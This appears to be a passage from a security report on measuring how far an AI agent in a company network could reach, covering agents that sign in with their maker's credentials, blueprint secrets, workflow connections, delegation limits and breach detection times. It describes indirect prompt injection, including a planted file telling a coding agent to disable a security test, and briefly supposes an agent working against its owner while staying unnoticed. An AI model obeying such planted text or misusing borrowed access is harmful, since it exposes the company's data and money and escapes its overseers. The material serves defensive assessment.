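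This works when all the conditions belong to one account and are already in the records. When the credential and the route come from different systems, as with the wholesaler's file server, the assessor still needs the repeated calculation.

### Agents that act as someone else

SpecterOps (2026) announced on 28 July that BloodHound Enterprise, the commercial version of BloodHound, would cover Microsoft's agents. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) explains how. Shamir is SpecterOps's head of research and development, so this is a vendor's account of its own product, and it gives no error rates or customer results. *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*, also from SpecterOps, describes the extension as a preview. SpecterOps's account of the underlying Microsoft platform is easier to trust, because Microsoft's pages and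 outside researchers describe much of the same behaviour.

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, a maker (the person who builds an agent) can let the agent sign in to another service with the maker's own credentials. Microsoft states that the agent then uses those credentials for everyone who talks to it, and warns that this could expose data or capabilities too widely.

Makers have ordinary reasons to choose this setting. In a Microsoft support forum, Duffy (2026) describes wanting colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow, a service-desk system, through an agent that used Duffy's own read-only access. Switching the tool to maker-provided credentials made this possible. *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio* points out that an agent that starts by itself, such as when an email arrives, cannot ask somebody to sign in, so it needs credentials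 that someone set up beforehand. A Microsoft notice that Itelio reposted gives 25 August 2026 as the release date for a control, off by default, that lets administrators block maker credentials.

Shamir follows one path from a low-privileged employee to an Azure resource:

| Step | Record that supplies it |
|---|---|
| The employee may use the agent | The agent's sharing settings |
| The agent signs in as its maker | The credential setting on the agent's tool |
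| The maker can open the Azure resource | Azure role assignments |

Each setting is reasonable by itself, and an administrator who looks up the employee in Azure will find no access. The path appears only when someone joins the three records. BloodHound draws the middle step as an arrow called AZAgent_ActsAs, but only after confirming that the agent does not act as the person using it.

Even a confirmed arrow can overstate the employee's access. As Shamir describes it, the arrow leads to the maker's identity, and the search continues to whatever that identity can reach. But the agent has only the tools that the maker connected. Suppose Duffy also managed an Azure vault full of passwords. A search that continued from the agent to Duffy's account would include the vault, even though colleagues could not get into it through a read-only ServiceNow tool. Shamir's example doesn't specify the tool,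 so the last step needs a check that the agent's connection can reach the Azure resource.

The path can also start outside the company. If a maker turns off user sign-in, anyone with the link can talk to the agent. If the agent still uses the maker's credentials, an anonymous caller may get data from a private system. Different teams may review these two settings, and the company may want public access for a customer-service agent. Turning off sign-in doesn't change what the agent can reach, but it increases the number of people who could try to misuse it.

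#### One blueprint, many identities

A blueprint can produce up to 250 agent identities in each tenant, which is one organisation's separate Entra directory. None of these identities has a credential of its own. Datadog Security Labs explains that the blueprint is the only place where anyone can add a credential, and that signing in as an agent takes two exchanges:

1. The software presents the blueprint's secret and names the agent identity it wants. Entra returns a token for the blueprint's local account.
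2. The software presents that token and receives another one, which lets it act as the chosen agent.

Anyone who holds the blueprint's secret can name a different agent identity at step 1, and so can anyone with permission to add a new secret to the blueprint. The BloodHound extension therefore draws arrows from a blueprint to its agent identities, and from each identity to its Azure and directory permissions.

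A single agent's blast radius depends heavily on where its blueprint's secret is stored. If a cloud platform keeps the secret and gives the agent only finished tokens, the agent can use only its own identity. If the secret is on the agent's server, an agent that reads it can act as any other agent from the same blueprint. The wholesaler's invoice agent has a route to the HR system but no credential for it. It would gain one if the company built an HR agent from the same blueprint, gave that agent's identity access to the HR system, and left the blueprint's secret on the invoice agent's server.

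A supplier's blueprint can also have agents in a customer's tenant. In a second *Entra Agent ID* post (2026), Datadog Security Labs showed that an attacker who controls the blueprint can sign in as those agents. The customer's records can show that the blueprint belongs to a supplier, but not which of the supplier's staff can add a secret to it.

#### Workflows with their own connections

Copilot Studio agents can hand work to automated workflows, called flows, in Microsoft's Power Automate. A flow signs in to other services through its own saved connections, and it may call a child flow that has different connections. Shamir notes that when a request reaches the last service, the identity of the person who started it may not affect whether it is allowed. The assessor has to follow the connections from flow to flow, because they can't predict the result from either the person's permissions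 or the agent's.

An agent can also gain access by editing a flow. According to Microsoft, any owner of a shared flow can add or remove actions and use its connections, though they cannot modify another owner's credentials. A shared connection works only in the flow where it was created, but an owner can rewrite that flow to do something new with it. If an agent gets control of an owner's account, the graph should therefore include every account that the flow's connections use.

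### Influence over an agent

The employee in Shamir's example can use the maker's credential only by asking the agent, which might refuse, misunderstand her or have no suitable tool. The same uncertainty applies to anyone else who can affect what the agent does.

A co-author may be able to change the agent's instructions or tools while it still uses somebody else's credentials. People with no access to the agent can try to influence it through the text it reads. In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a repository where a file contains instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. Someone could plant that file without any permissions on the developer's account, as long as they had a way to get text into the repository.

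Holding a credential has a more predictable effect than sending hostile text to a language model. A login system accepts anyone who presents the right key from an allowed place, so an assessor who repeats a test can expect the same result unless someone changes the configuration. The model's response depends on the wording of the text, what else is in the model's context, and the model version.

*Bounded Agents* cites two measurements of how often such attacks succeed. In the Gray Swan IPI Arena, attackers made 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 leading models. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. On the TRAP benchmark, success rates for six leading models ranged from 13% to 43%. The two ranges do not overlap, so an assessor should not copy either into a company's graph as if it described the company's own agent.

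An attacker who can keep trying may well succeed even if each attempt has a low chance of working. If every email to the invoice mailbox had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 100 emails would give a 39% chance that at least one worked. If the chance per email were 8.5%, ten emails would give a 59% chance. Real attempts are not independent. An agent that ignores one message will probably ignore a close copy, but an attacker who learns from failures may have a better chance than these calculations give.

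For this reason the graph needs different labels for different kinds of control:

- **Can sign in as:** the agent or person holds a working credential, or can make the system issue one.
- **Can edit:** they can change a workflow or an agent's tools. A conventional workflow runs a new action as written, with no model to persuade.
- **Can influence:** they can put text in front of a model. Write access to an agent's standing instructions belongs here too, although it is much more likely to work than an email, since models are trained to follow their instructions.

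The assessor can treat influence steps like BloodHound's non-traversable arrows, keeping them on the map but leaving them out of the main search. The assessor can then run a second search, assuming that every model obeys. This is the same method as assuming that a login check fails, and the results of the two searches should stay separate for the same reason.

An influence arrow into the invoice agent affects how likely the agent is to go wrong, while an arrow out of it can extend the blast radius. For example, if the invoice agent can write to a folder that a second agent reads, it may be able to get the second agent to use access that the invoice agent lacks, without obtaining any credential.

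### A proof that reach cannot grow, and where it fails

All this tracing would be unnecessary if delegation could only reduce access. *Bounded Agents*, published in August 2026, proves that this is so for systems that follow certain rules. A person, *p*₀, gives a task to an agent, *p*₁, which may pass part of it to another agent, *p*₂, and so on. Each of them has a scope, *S*, made up of permitted resources *R*, permitted types of action *A*, permitted classes of data *D*, and forbidden combinations of actions *X*. When one hands work to the next, the new scope combines the delegator's scope with the limits of the delegate's role:

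*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

The delegate keeps only the resources, actions and data that both allow, and takes on every prohibition from either. The theorem is that, at every step *i* in the chain,

BR(*pᵢ*) ⊆ BR(*pᵢ*₋₁),

where BR is the paper's maximal blast radius: the resources in an agent's scope whose weights fit within its remaining budget. Anything the delegate can reach, the delegator could reach too.

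An intersection cannot add a resource, so the delegate's scope contains only resources in the delegator's scope. The delegate's budget ceiling is no higher than the delegator's, and it inherits the delegator's past usage, so its remaining budget is no larger. Any resource that passes both tests for the delegate must therefore pass both for the delegator, and the same argument applies at each later step.

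A sub-agent must inherit its parent's consumption. Suppose an agent with a ceiling of 1.0 has used 0.7, leaving 0.3, and delegates to a sub-agent with a ceiling of 0.8. If the sub-agent inherits the 0.7, it has 0.1 left. If its count starts from zero, it has 0.8 left and may be able to reach resources that its parent no longer can, despite its lower ceiling.

The theorem allows reach to stay the same along the chain, so a long chain is not necessarily safer than a short one. It also covers only one chain at a time, so two sub-agents working in parallel could each stay within the limit but together exceed it, unless they share a single count. *Bounded Agents* also reports tests on 99 chains of two to eight steps, all with the expected results. These tests show that the software follows its own rules, but they cannot show that a company's existing systems do.

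Agents that use their maker's credentials break the rules at the first step. Suppose the employee can open the staff handbook, while the maker can open both the handbook and an Azure vault. Under the theorem's rule, an agent working for the employee could reach the handbook at most, because the vault is outside the employee's scope. In Copilot Studio with maker credentials, the vault checks the maker's account and lets the agent in:

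| Who is acting | Resources if scope narrows | Resources with maker credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Handbook | Handbook |
| Agent | Handbook | Handbook and vault |

The theorem's premise fails for this agent, so the theorem does not apply. Starting the chain with the maker, who set up the connection, gives a correct and useful upper limit, since the agent cannot reach more than the maker could. But the employee decides what to ask for, and the limit does not measure how much access the employee has gained. The same problem occurs each time a child flow in Power Automate switches to its own connections. It also occurs with blueprint inheritance, which adds the blueprint's permissions to the agent's own, while the theorem requires an intersection.

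A company can restore the premise by making the agent act as the person using it. Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, describes this "on behalf of" arrangement, in which the agent does tasks for a signed-in user. The vault would then check the employee's account and deny access. However, Duffy's colleagues would each need access to ServiceNow, which the maker's credentials had made unnecessary. An agent that starts by itself at night also has no signed-in user to act for.

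### What the BloodHound extension omits

Shamir lists several relationships that the extension does not draw, because SpecterOps cannot yet collect and validate them reliably:

- who shares a connection with whom,
- which identity a connection gives access to,
- who may run a flow without being able to edit it,
- several relationships involving data in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers who build agents.

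The extension's coverage of Foundry is generally limited. It includes Foundry projects and account-wide roles, but support for Foundry's agents, their identities and their links to other agents is still under development. A short list of paths therefore offers little reassurance to a company whose agents run mainly on Foundry.

The extension includes flows and the connections they use, but it lacks the step from a connection to an identity, so a path through a flow may stop just before the account that matters. The access a person gains from permission to run a flow is also hard to infer, because it depends on how the flow is shared. Microsoft's *Manage connection access while sharing button flows to enable richer scenario* explains that a shared flow can use the owner's connection or ask each person to supply their own. The person gains some use of the owner's access only if the flow uses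 the owner's connection. If BloodHound always assumed that it did, it would draw false paths for every flow that asks people to supply their own.

The more guesses a path depends on, the more likely it is to be false. If each guessed step is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a path with three guessed steps exists only 51% of the time. A security team will soon stop using the tool if half the paths it works to close were never open.

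SpecterOps made the opposite choice for older Windows networks. Robbins explains that BloodHound's collector for these networks cannot gather firewall rules, but the tool still draws the remote-login steps, and SpecterOps accepts that a firewall may block some of them. It based this choice on several years of work in hundreds of corporate networks, where it found little internal separation. Like Heat-ray's decision to ignore network routes, this suits office networks better than isolated servers. Nobody has comparable experience of how companies share agent connections, so leaving out steps through those connections is probably right for a general-purpose product.

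It is less suitable for an assessor who wants an upper limit. A missing step can hide every system beyond it, while a false path adds an hour of checking. Shamir gives no figures for how common the missing relationships are. The assessor should record them as unknown, not absent, and report both a count from confirmed steps and a larger count that includes every step the records do not rule out. With a single agent, someone can narrow the gap by opening the sharing page of each flow the agent calls and asking the owner whose account each connection uses.

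## Studies of reachable systems in real organisations

Few researchers have published measurements of how far an intruder could move through a real company's network. The data are sensitive because a complete credential graph would show an attacker how to break in. For that reason, Dunagan and colleagues analysed only one organisation in detail. The later studies each draw on one to three networks. They also count different things, so their main numbers look more contradictory than they are.

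Dunagan and colleagues tested Heat-ray in 2009 on an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. They combined about a week of login records with records of group membership and administrator rights to work out where an intruder could go from each machine. From almost any machine, an intruder could take over many others. Heat-ray then proposed configuration changes that cut by 96% the number of machines from which an intruder could reach a large part of the organisation.

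The 96% figure refers to starting points, so an intruder who landed on one of the remaining machines could still reach a large part of the organisation. The figure also depends on which changes a working company would accept. The researchers' guidelines removed administrator rights from overly large groups and restored them only to accounts that had logged in to the machines concerned. The login records covered only about a week, so someone who needed those rights once a quarter could easily have lost them. The guidelines also limited powerful accounts to signing in on a single secure machine, but the researchers found at least one that had to sign in on tens of machines.

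In 2009 Dunagan and colleagues knew of no identity snowball attack on a large enterprise's internal network, but that is long out of date. Ngo's 2026 thesis describes attack-graph analysis of Active Directory as standard industry practice, and cites a report by the security firm Mandiant that attackers exploited Active Directory in about 90% of the breaches the firm investigated.

### What one administrator's login adds

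Powell (2019), in *The epidemiology of lateral movement*, modelled an intruder as an infection spreading through a real Windows network of 3,791 systems. For each system, Powell counted how many others an intruder starting there could reach through a chain of stolen credentials.

The simplest version of the graph used only local administrator accounts, whose credentials stay permanently on the machine they belong to. Powell then added administrators' sessions from seven days of login records. A session can leave the administrator's credentials exposed until sign-out, and sometimes until the machine restarts.

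| Credentials in the graph | Other systems reachable, on average |
|---|---|
| Local accounts | 2.9 |
| Local accounts, with their remote logins disabled | 1.9 |
| Local accounts and administrators' sessions | 373 |
| The same, with Remote Credential Guard on every system | 270 |

(Remote Credential Guard is a Windows feature that protects an administrator's credentials during a remote login.)

Adding a week of sessions increased the average reach more than 100-fold, to 373 systems, but probably hardly any system had a reach near that average. Powell found exposed credentials from these sessions on only 362 systems, about one in ten. If each of those led to nearly the whole network and every other system led almost nowhere, the average would be about 360. Other results also suggest that few starting points led far. Only 35 of about 2,000 local administrator accounts could reach any system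 with an administrator's session. An intruder who phished a random workstation had about a 4% chance of landing one login away from a domain administrator, who controls the whole Windows domain.

Powell confirms the mechanism that Heat-ray relied on, but not its finding that almost any machine was a good place to start an attack. The two graphs are not quite comparable, because Powell added only administrators' sessions, while Heat-ray used logins more generally. Powell also thought the local accounts in this network were well configured, and another company's might not be.

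The protections in the table helped some systems more than others. Disabling remote logins by local accounts cut one system's reach from 80 systems to 3, but another's only from 80 to 67. Remote Credential Guard mostly affected servers, so it did not reduce the 4% risk from phishing a workstation. It might help more with an AI agent, which usually runs on a server, though Powell notes that intruders have ways around it.

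Powell assumed that credential theft always works and is never noticed, so every figure in the table is an upper limit for the credentials in the graph. The graph also leaves out firewalls. Powell presents the method as the contribution and warns that the numbers apply to one network and are of no interest to a general audience. That warning seems right about the 373, but the gap between 2.9 and 373 is more useful because it shows how wrong an assessor can be after leaving out one kind of record.

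### Login records and permission records

A company can build a graph from permission records, which list what each account may do, or from login records, which list what people and programs did during some period. The two graphs can differ a great deal.

The wholesaler's invoice agent can reach four of the company's six other systems by combining routes and credentials. If the assessor had only login records and drew an arrow wherever one machine had logged in to another, the agent would appear to reach only the invoice application, which its host logs in to every night. There would be no arrow to the file server, because nobody has ever logged in to it from the agent's host. The agent could still take the file-server account from the invoice application and make that login for the first time.

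Permission records have the opposite problem. They might show that twelve administrators are allowed to sign in to the agent's host, but if none of them ever does, the host never holds their credentials and the agent cannot steal them. A graph that treated all twelve accounts as available would greatly exaggerate the agent's reach.

It makes sense to use login records to find where credentials are likely to be exposed, and permission records to find which systems those credentials open. Dunagan and colleagues built their graphs this way, as did Powell. A graph built from login records alone is likely to leave out moves that no one has made before but an intruder could.

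#### Chen and colleagues' simulated intruder

Chen and colleagues built their 2019 graph from a large enterprise's event logs and network traffic. It has 5,863 users, 4,474 hosts and three applications, with 8,413 records of a user accessing a host and 6,230 records of one host communicating with another through an application. The access records average only about 1.4 hosts per user. In Powell's network, a machine with an exposed administrator session led directly to about 1,500 others on average, because Powell looked up everything the administrator was allowed to open.

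In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, an intruder who started on five random hosts, about 0.1% of the total, could reach more than half of all hosts. The users, hosts and connections were real, but the researchers had no measurements of how hard each host was to break into. They drew the break-in probabilities and each host's resistance at random and averaged the results over ten trials, so the result depends on invented defences. Their formula also overstates the chance that a host is compromised.

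Their results on limiting access depend less on these random draws. Looking only at which users could access which hosts, they split some users' access across separate accounts, starting with the most widely used hosts. Splitting 15% of the access records cut the intruder's reach to nearly a third of the original. This required many extra accounts, which staff might refuse to use.

Chen and colleagues also used traces of real lateral movement, with 2,001 paths that all began at one compromised host in a network of 2,010 hosts. With no defences, the intruder reached nearly every host. This is weak evidence about ordinary networks, since the dataset exists only because an intruder had already spread. Protecting fewer than 1.5% of the connections cut the reach to about 10%, but in this test a recorded path ended when it met a protected connection. A real intruder, or an agent that tries another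 tool when one fails, could look for another route.

#### Three networks measured the same way

*D2M* (Freitas, Wicker and colleagues, 2020) applied one method to three networks, so it is the best evidence of how much networks differ. It used 30 days of login records for Los Alamos National Laboratory and two anonymised enterprise networks from Microsoft. A simulated intruder started on a random machine that held only an ordinary user's credential and tried to reach the domain controller, the server that controls who can log in to what. The researchers did not know which machine was the domain controller, so they chose the one that looked most central in the login records.

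They did not know which credentials each machine held either, so they simulated three levels of strictness, with a domain administrator's credential on one machine in 20 at the loosest level, one in 50 at the middle level and one in 80 at the strictest. They also varied the number of lesser administrators' credentials. The table gives the share of simulated attacks that reached the domain controller.

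| Network | Loose | Middle | Strict | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 100 machines | 77% | 80% | 0% | 53% |
| Microsoft, 2,039 machines | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Los Alamos, 14,813 machines | 97% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Freitas and colleagues conclude that stricter handling of credentials generally makes a network less vulnerable, but their results support this only weakly. The only large improvement was in the smallest network at the strictest level, where one or two of the 100 machines would hold a domain administrator's credential. In the other two networks, strictness made almost no difference, and moving from loose to middle strictness slightly increased the attackers' success rate in all three.

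They also conclude that well-connected networks are more vulnerable. Los Alamos had about 15 recorded connections per machine, compared with about three in the small Microsoft network and two in the larger one. The three networks rank in the same order for vulnerability as for connectedness, and the explanation is plausible, but so small a comparison cannot rule out some other difference between them. The simulated intruder moved mostly along connections that someone had already used, so a network where people rarely log in to each other's machines would look safe even if their permissions were very wide.

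Stricter policies did make attacks longer. At Los Alamos, an intruder with no map of the network passed through an average of 45 machines on the way to the domain controller at the loosest level, 90 at the middle level and 249 at the strictest. At five minutes per move, 45 machines would take less than four hours and 249 would take almost 21 hours. That extra time could greatly increase the chance of stopping the intruder, but a company that looked only at the reachable set would miss this benefit because the set barely changed.

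### How reach changes during the day

An administrator's session can disappear when the administrator signs out, so an agent may be able to reach different systems at noon than at midnight. Ngo had unusually long records of sessions, covering 102 days in 2022 at an anonymous organisation with 270 users and 338 computers. The records contain 14,249 sessions but only 1,015 distinct pairs of user and computer, so people mostly signed in to the same machines repeatedly. Typical employee sessions lasted about eight hours and were more common during working hours.

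Without data on the organisation's permissions, Ngo placed these sessions at random on a synthetic Active Directory graph with 2,624 points. The defender then added ten decoys, and simulated attackers tried to reach a domain administrator without meeting a decoy. They succeeded 5.83% of the time on average, and more often when more people were signed in (the correlation was 0.59). Some of that increase is built into the model, because each session adds an arrow, and extra arrows can create paths but never remove them. The daily pattern of logins comes from a real organisation, but the size of its effect on reach was measured in the simulation.

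New pairs of user and computer kept appearing throughout the 102 days, with a burst in the sixth week. Ngo had placed the decoys using only about the first 250 hours of data, and they performed noticeably worse during that burst. This is a reason for caution about the one-week windows that Dunagan and colleagues and Powell used, because a week of data covers most habits but can miss an administrator who signs in to a server once a month.

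A single scan misses much more. Suppose an administrator signs in to the agent's host for one hour each day. A scan at a random time has about a 4% chance of finding the session, while an agent that runs all day will always be running during it. The wholesaler's invoice agent works at night, when fewer administrators are signed in, but this protects the company only if the agent's process stops in the morning and administrators sign out properly in the evening.

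### Industry figures on paths to the top

Security companies and analysts publish figures that cover more organisations, usually with less detail about their methods. Many of these figures concern Tier 0, Microsoft's name for the accounts and servers that have full control over Active Directory. Ngo cites Atkinson's 2025 report that about 70% of users in surveyed networks had at least one path to Tier 0.

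In Powell's network, only about 230 of roughly 3,600 systems (6%) could reach a session belonging to a domain administrator. This figure and Atkinson's may both be right, since Atkinson's counts users rather than systems. Active Directory graphs like those Ngo describes also include steps that Powell left out, such as the right to reset another user's password or add someone to a group. Powell's figure also comes from a single network, which may have been better run than most.

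Two other figures in Ngo's thesis need more careful reading. A 2020 survey by Enterprise Management Associates found that penetration testers, whom companies hire to break in, achieved full compromise in "up to" 82% of the networks they assessed, which is a maximum rather than an average. Microsoft reported in 2022 that 88% of enterprises affected by a cyberattack had not followed best practice for Active Directory. Without the same figure for enterprises that were not attacked, we can't tell whether bad practice made an attack more likely.

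Measuring paths to Tier 0 suits the way companies use these tools. SpecterOps (2025), which sells one of them, reports that efforts to secure identities almost always focus on restricting access to the most highly privileged ones. But paths to Tier 0 are a poor measure of what an AI agent could do, because an agent can cause serious harm with access well below that level. The wholesaler's agent submits payments as part of its job and can reach the customer database with a password from the backup server, and neither requires control over Active Directory.

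### Starting assumptions for an unmeasured network

The results from Freitas and colleagues are a strong argument against using a published figure, such as the "more than half" from Chen and colleagues, when an assessor has no graph of a company's network. One method, applied to three networks, gave success rates of 0.5%, 53% and 98%, and network size did not predict the rate. No published average is likely to be close for a particular company, and even a correct average for the company could be badly wrong for the one server where its agent runs.

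These studies suggest that a few accounts and connections usually provide most of the reach. In Powell's network, about a tenth of the systems probably gave wide reach. In Heat-ray's organisation, almost any machine did, but a limited set of changes removed most of that reach. Chen and colleagues also greatly reduced reach by changing a small share of the access. However, all of these researchers were looking for easy fixes and might not have written up a network that had none.

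For one agent, the assessor can do without a graph of the whole company and begin with these checks on the agent's host:

1. List every account that has signed in to the host over several months, including accounts that run scripts.
2. Look up which systems each of those accounts can administer.
3. Treat all of these accounts as available to the agent, unless the company can show that their logins leave no usable credentials behind.

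If the company cannot produce the login records, it is safer to assume that an administrator signs in to the agent's host. Suppose a domain administrator at the wholesaler, whose account opens all six systems, signs in to install updates. The agent would gain access to the HR system but still have no network route to payroll, so its reach would rise from four systems to five. In a company with no internal firewalls, the same login would give the agent access to every system.

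These studies are a weaker guide to access specific to AI agents. Their data date from 2022 or earlier, when few companies had given agents their own accounts, and they mostly cover office networks built around Windows logins. None of the researchers searched mailboxes or shared files for passwords, though an agent that reads email is most likely to find one there. They also did not trace what an agent can do through a maker's credentials or a workflow's saved connections. On the other hand, Powell and Heat-ray both ignored network routes, which would exaggerate the reach of an agent on an isolated server. An assessor therefore has to check the agent's mailbox, connections and network routes separately.

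## What breach statistics say about time to detection

The studies of real networks measured how far an intruder could get, but not how long the intruder would have before someone noticed. Security companies that investigate break-ins publish figures on this every year, nearly all from cases with human intruders. Dwell time is the number of days an intruder spends inside a network before being detected. Breakout time is the time between the intruder's first access and their first move to another system, called lateral movement.

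Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* covers the targeted attacks that the firm investigated during 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 days in 2024. It was 146 days in 2015, according to SecurityWeek.

The usual source for breakout time is the Global Threat Report (2026) from CrowdStrike, which sells monitoring software. Criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to break out, and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the average as 65% faster than the year before, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which analyses more than 750 major incidents, also describes attacks as faster in its title.

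Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has a much larger sample. It covers more than 31,000 incidents from October 2024 to November 2025, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, in which data definitely reached someone unauthorised. The key findings in its executive summary include neither dwell time nor breakout time. They do include a median of 43 days to fully fix a critical software flaw, but this is not a detection time, because a flaw can remain unfixed without any intruder ever using it.

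A much longer figure comes from IBM. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* gives IBM's latest mean time to identify and contain a breach as 247 days. The gap between 14 and 247 days looks like a contradiction, but the two figures measure different things:

| Source | Figure | What it measures | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | 14 days, median | Intruder's presence before detection | Its own investigations in 2025 |
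| CrowdStrike | 29 minutes, average | First access to first lateral movement | Criminal intrusions in 2025 |
| IBM, from ASIS International | 247 days, mean | Time to identify and contain a breach | IBM's 2026 analysis |

Fourteen days is about 700 times as long as 29 minutes. The ratio is only a rough comparison, because it divides one company's median by another company's average, but it suggests that a criminal intruder will usually have reached a second system long before the victim discovers that the first was compromised.

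### Who notices the intruder

Mandiant records whether the victim found the intrusion, an outsider reported it, or the attacker announced it. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) adds median dwell times for two of these groups:

| Who first noticed or told the victim | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware cases | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|
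| The victim's own staff or systems | 52% | 41% | 9 days |
| An outsider | 34% | 15% | 25 days |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% | No separate figure |

Outsiders tend to report intrusions that the victim has so far failed to notice, and those would have a long dwell time anyway. The difference between 9 and 25 days is therefore not a reliable measure of the time a company saves by doing its own monitoring. If companies got better at finding the easy cases themselves, the median for cases reported by outsiders could even rise, because only the hard ones would be left.

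An assessor also has to consider which of these groups could apply to an AI agent. Outsiders can report only what they can see. A supplier might phone about a double payment, and the police might find the wholesaler's customer records for sale, but nobody outside would know that the invoice agent had been reading the backup server. A malfunctioning agent is also unlikely to reveal the incident itself, as ransomware attackers do when they send a ransom note.

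### How the samples distort the figures

Suppose investigators have found ten intrusions, with dwell times of 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 16, 40, 122, 200 and 393 days. (These numbers are invented, and chosen to give a familiar median.) The median is 14 days, but the mean is about 80, and four of the ten intruders stayed for more than a month. A company that planned for 14 days would be prepared for only the five shortest intrusions.

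Now suppose three more intruders have each been inside for over 40 days and are still undetected. The median stay for all thirteen is 40 days, because the seventh-shortest stay is now the middle one. Published figures always leave these cases out, since an investigator can't measure the dwell time of an intrusion nobody has found. Analysts can't reliably correct for them either, because nobody knows how many there are.

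Ransom notes shorten dwell time because when criminals encrypt a company's files and demand money, the company learns of the intrusion on a day the criminals chose. Such a case shows only that the company's monitoring had not detected the intrusion by then. To estimate how quickly defenders find intruders unaided, an analyst would treat this dwell time as a minimum, much as medical researchers treat the time recorded for a patient who leaves a trial early.

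The mix of attackers also affects the median. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities. Each category had a median of 122 days. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers Mandiant observed, up from 8% the year before. The overall median could therefore have risen even if no company's monitoring had worsened. Similarly, some of the fall since 2015 may come from growth in ransomware, where the attackers want the victim to know about the breach.

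Investigators see only some of the companies that are breached. A company that handles a small intrusion itself may never call Mandiant, and including such cases would probably lower Mandiant's median. CrowdStrike sees many of its intrusions on the networks of customers who pay for monitoring, where defenders probably react faster than average. Its average breakout time also leaves out intruders who are stopped on the first machine, because they never break out. Verizon depends less on one list of clients, since it collects cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensics firms, but it acknowledges that it often lacks the specific details of an incident.

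Some dwell times may also be underestimated because the evidence of entry is gone. Intrusions using Brickstorm, a program that gives attackers hidden access to network equipment, lasted an average of 393 days in Mandiant's cases, while companies typically keep logs for 90 days. If the oldest surviving traces are three months old, an investigator may not be able to show that the intruder arrived earlier.

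### Whether the figures apply to an agent

Dwell time starts when an intruder gets in, but the wholesaler's agent already has access through an account the company gave it, so its time to detection starts at its first unauthorised action. North Korean IT workers are the nearest human parallel in Mandiant's data because they also have company-issued accounts. Their median dwell time of 122 days shows how long someone with a valid account can go unnoticed. It is a poor estimate for an agent because these workers may spend much of that time doing the job they took, and they have good reason to avoid attention.

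An agent deliberately working against its owner might behave like that. A malfunctioning agent might be much easier to find, unless its mistakes look like normal work. A manipulated agent is probably closer to the criminal cases, because an outsider who has tricked it into making payments wants the money before anyone looks.

Few breaches in the statistics involve insiders of any kind. Verizon attributes 5% of breaches in manufacturing and 22% in education to people inside the organisation, including employees who accidentally leave documents behind. Breaches caused by software acting on its own are rarer still. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's announcement of its report (Kutscher, 2026), attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures and does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches.

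Defenders also can't safely assume that an agent will take at least the average breakout time of 29 minutes. A human intruder may spend part of that time working out which system they have reached and looking for a credential. The invoice agent starts with a token for the invoice application, and its host can already reach that application over the network, so it could log in within seconds.

An agent can also do serious harm without any lateral movement. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes Snarky Spider, a criminal group that phones employees and tricks them into giving up their single sign-on accounts. The group has gone from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. It doesn't need to move to another system, so the attack has no breakout time. A fraudulent payment submitted by an invoice agent wouldn't have one either.

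Criminals who break into networks often pass the access to a second group. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, and he attributes the drop to the first group now often installing the second group's tools during the break-in. The widely quoted 22-second figure measures how quickly access changes hands, so an assessor can infer little from it about how fast a person or software moves through a network.

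Some of these reports have only recently begun to cover automated attacks. Earlier editions of CrowdStrike's Threat Hunting Report counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). The new edition adds automated attacks, so its totals are not directly comparable with those of earlier years.

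Speed may make an agent easier to detect, since a rule can easily spot 200 logins in a minute. But a person still has to read the resulting alert, which takes as long as it would if the intruder were human. An assessor can therefore learn more from the delays in the company's own monitoring than from an industry median.

### Six stages of delay

The wholesaler's agent logged in to the file server at 01:10, and the company contained it at 08:30. Dividing that time into stages shows where it went. The table also shows what would happen if the login left no usable log, or if it happened on a weekend when nobody was reading alerts. (The extra times are invented, like the originals.)

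| Stage | Ordinary weeknight | Missing log | Unstaffed weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file server records the login | 01:10 | No record exists | No change |
| The record reaches the monitoring software | 01:20 | Nothing arrives | No change, but a broken connection may stay broken until Monday |
| A rule fires | 01:25 | The rule has nothing to examine | No change |
| An analyst opens the alert | 07:30 | There is no alert to open | The alert waits until Monday |
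| The analyst recognises a real problem | 07:40 | Someone must notice another sign, such as a supplier's complaint | Recognition may take longer because of the backlog |
| The company contains the agent | 08:30 | Staff may not know which credentials to revoke | Containment starts on Monday |

On the weeknight, the alert went unopened for six hours and five minutes, 83% of the total time. A rule that fired at the moment of the login would have saved no time, because the analyst would still have opened the alert at 07:30.

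If the login happened at 01:10 on a Saturday, the analyst would recognise it on Monday, 54 and a half hours later, assuming no backlog. If the agent were equally likely to go wrong on any night of the week, the alert would wait about six hours on five nights, 54 hours on Saturday and 30 hours on Sunday. The average wait would be about 16 hours, but the median would be six, so a company that reported only its median would obscure the weekend delays.

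#### Missing and late logs

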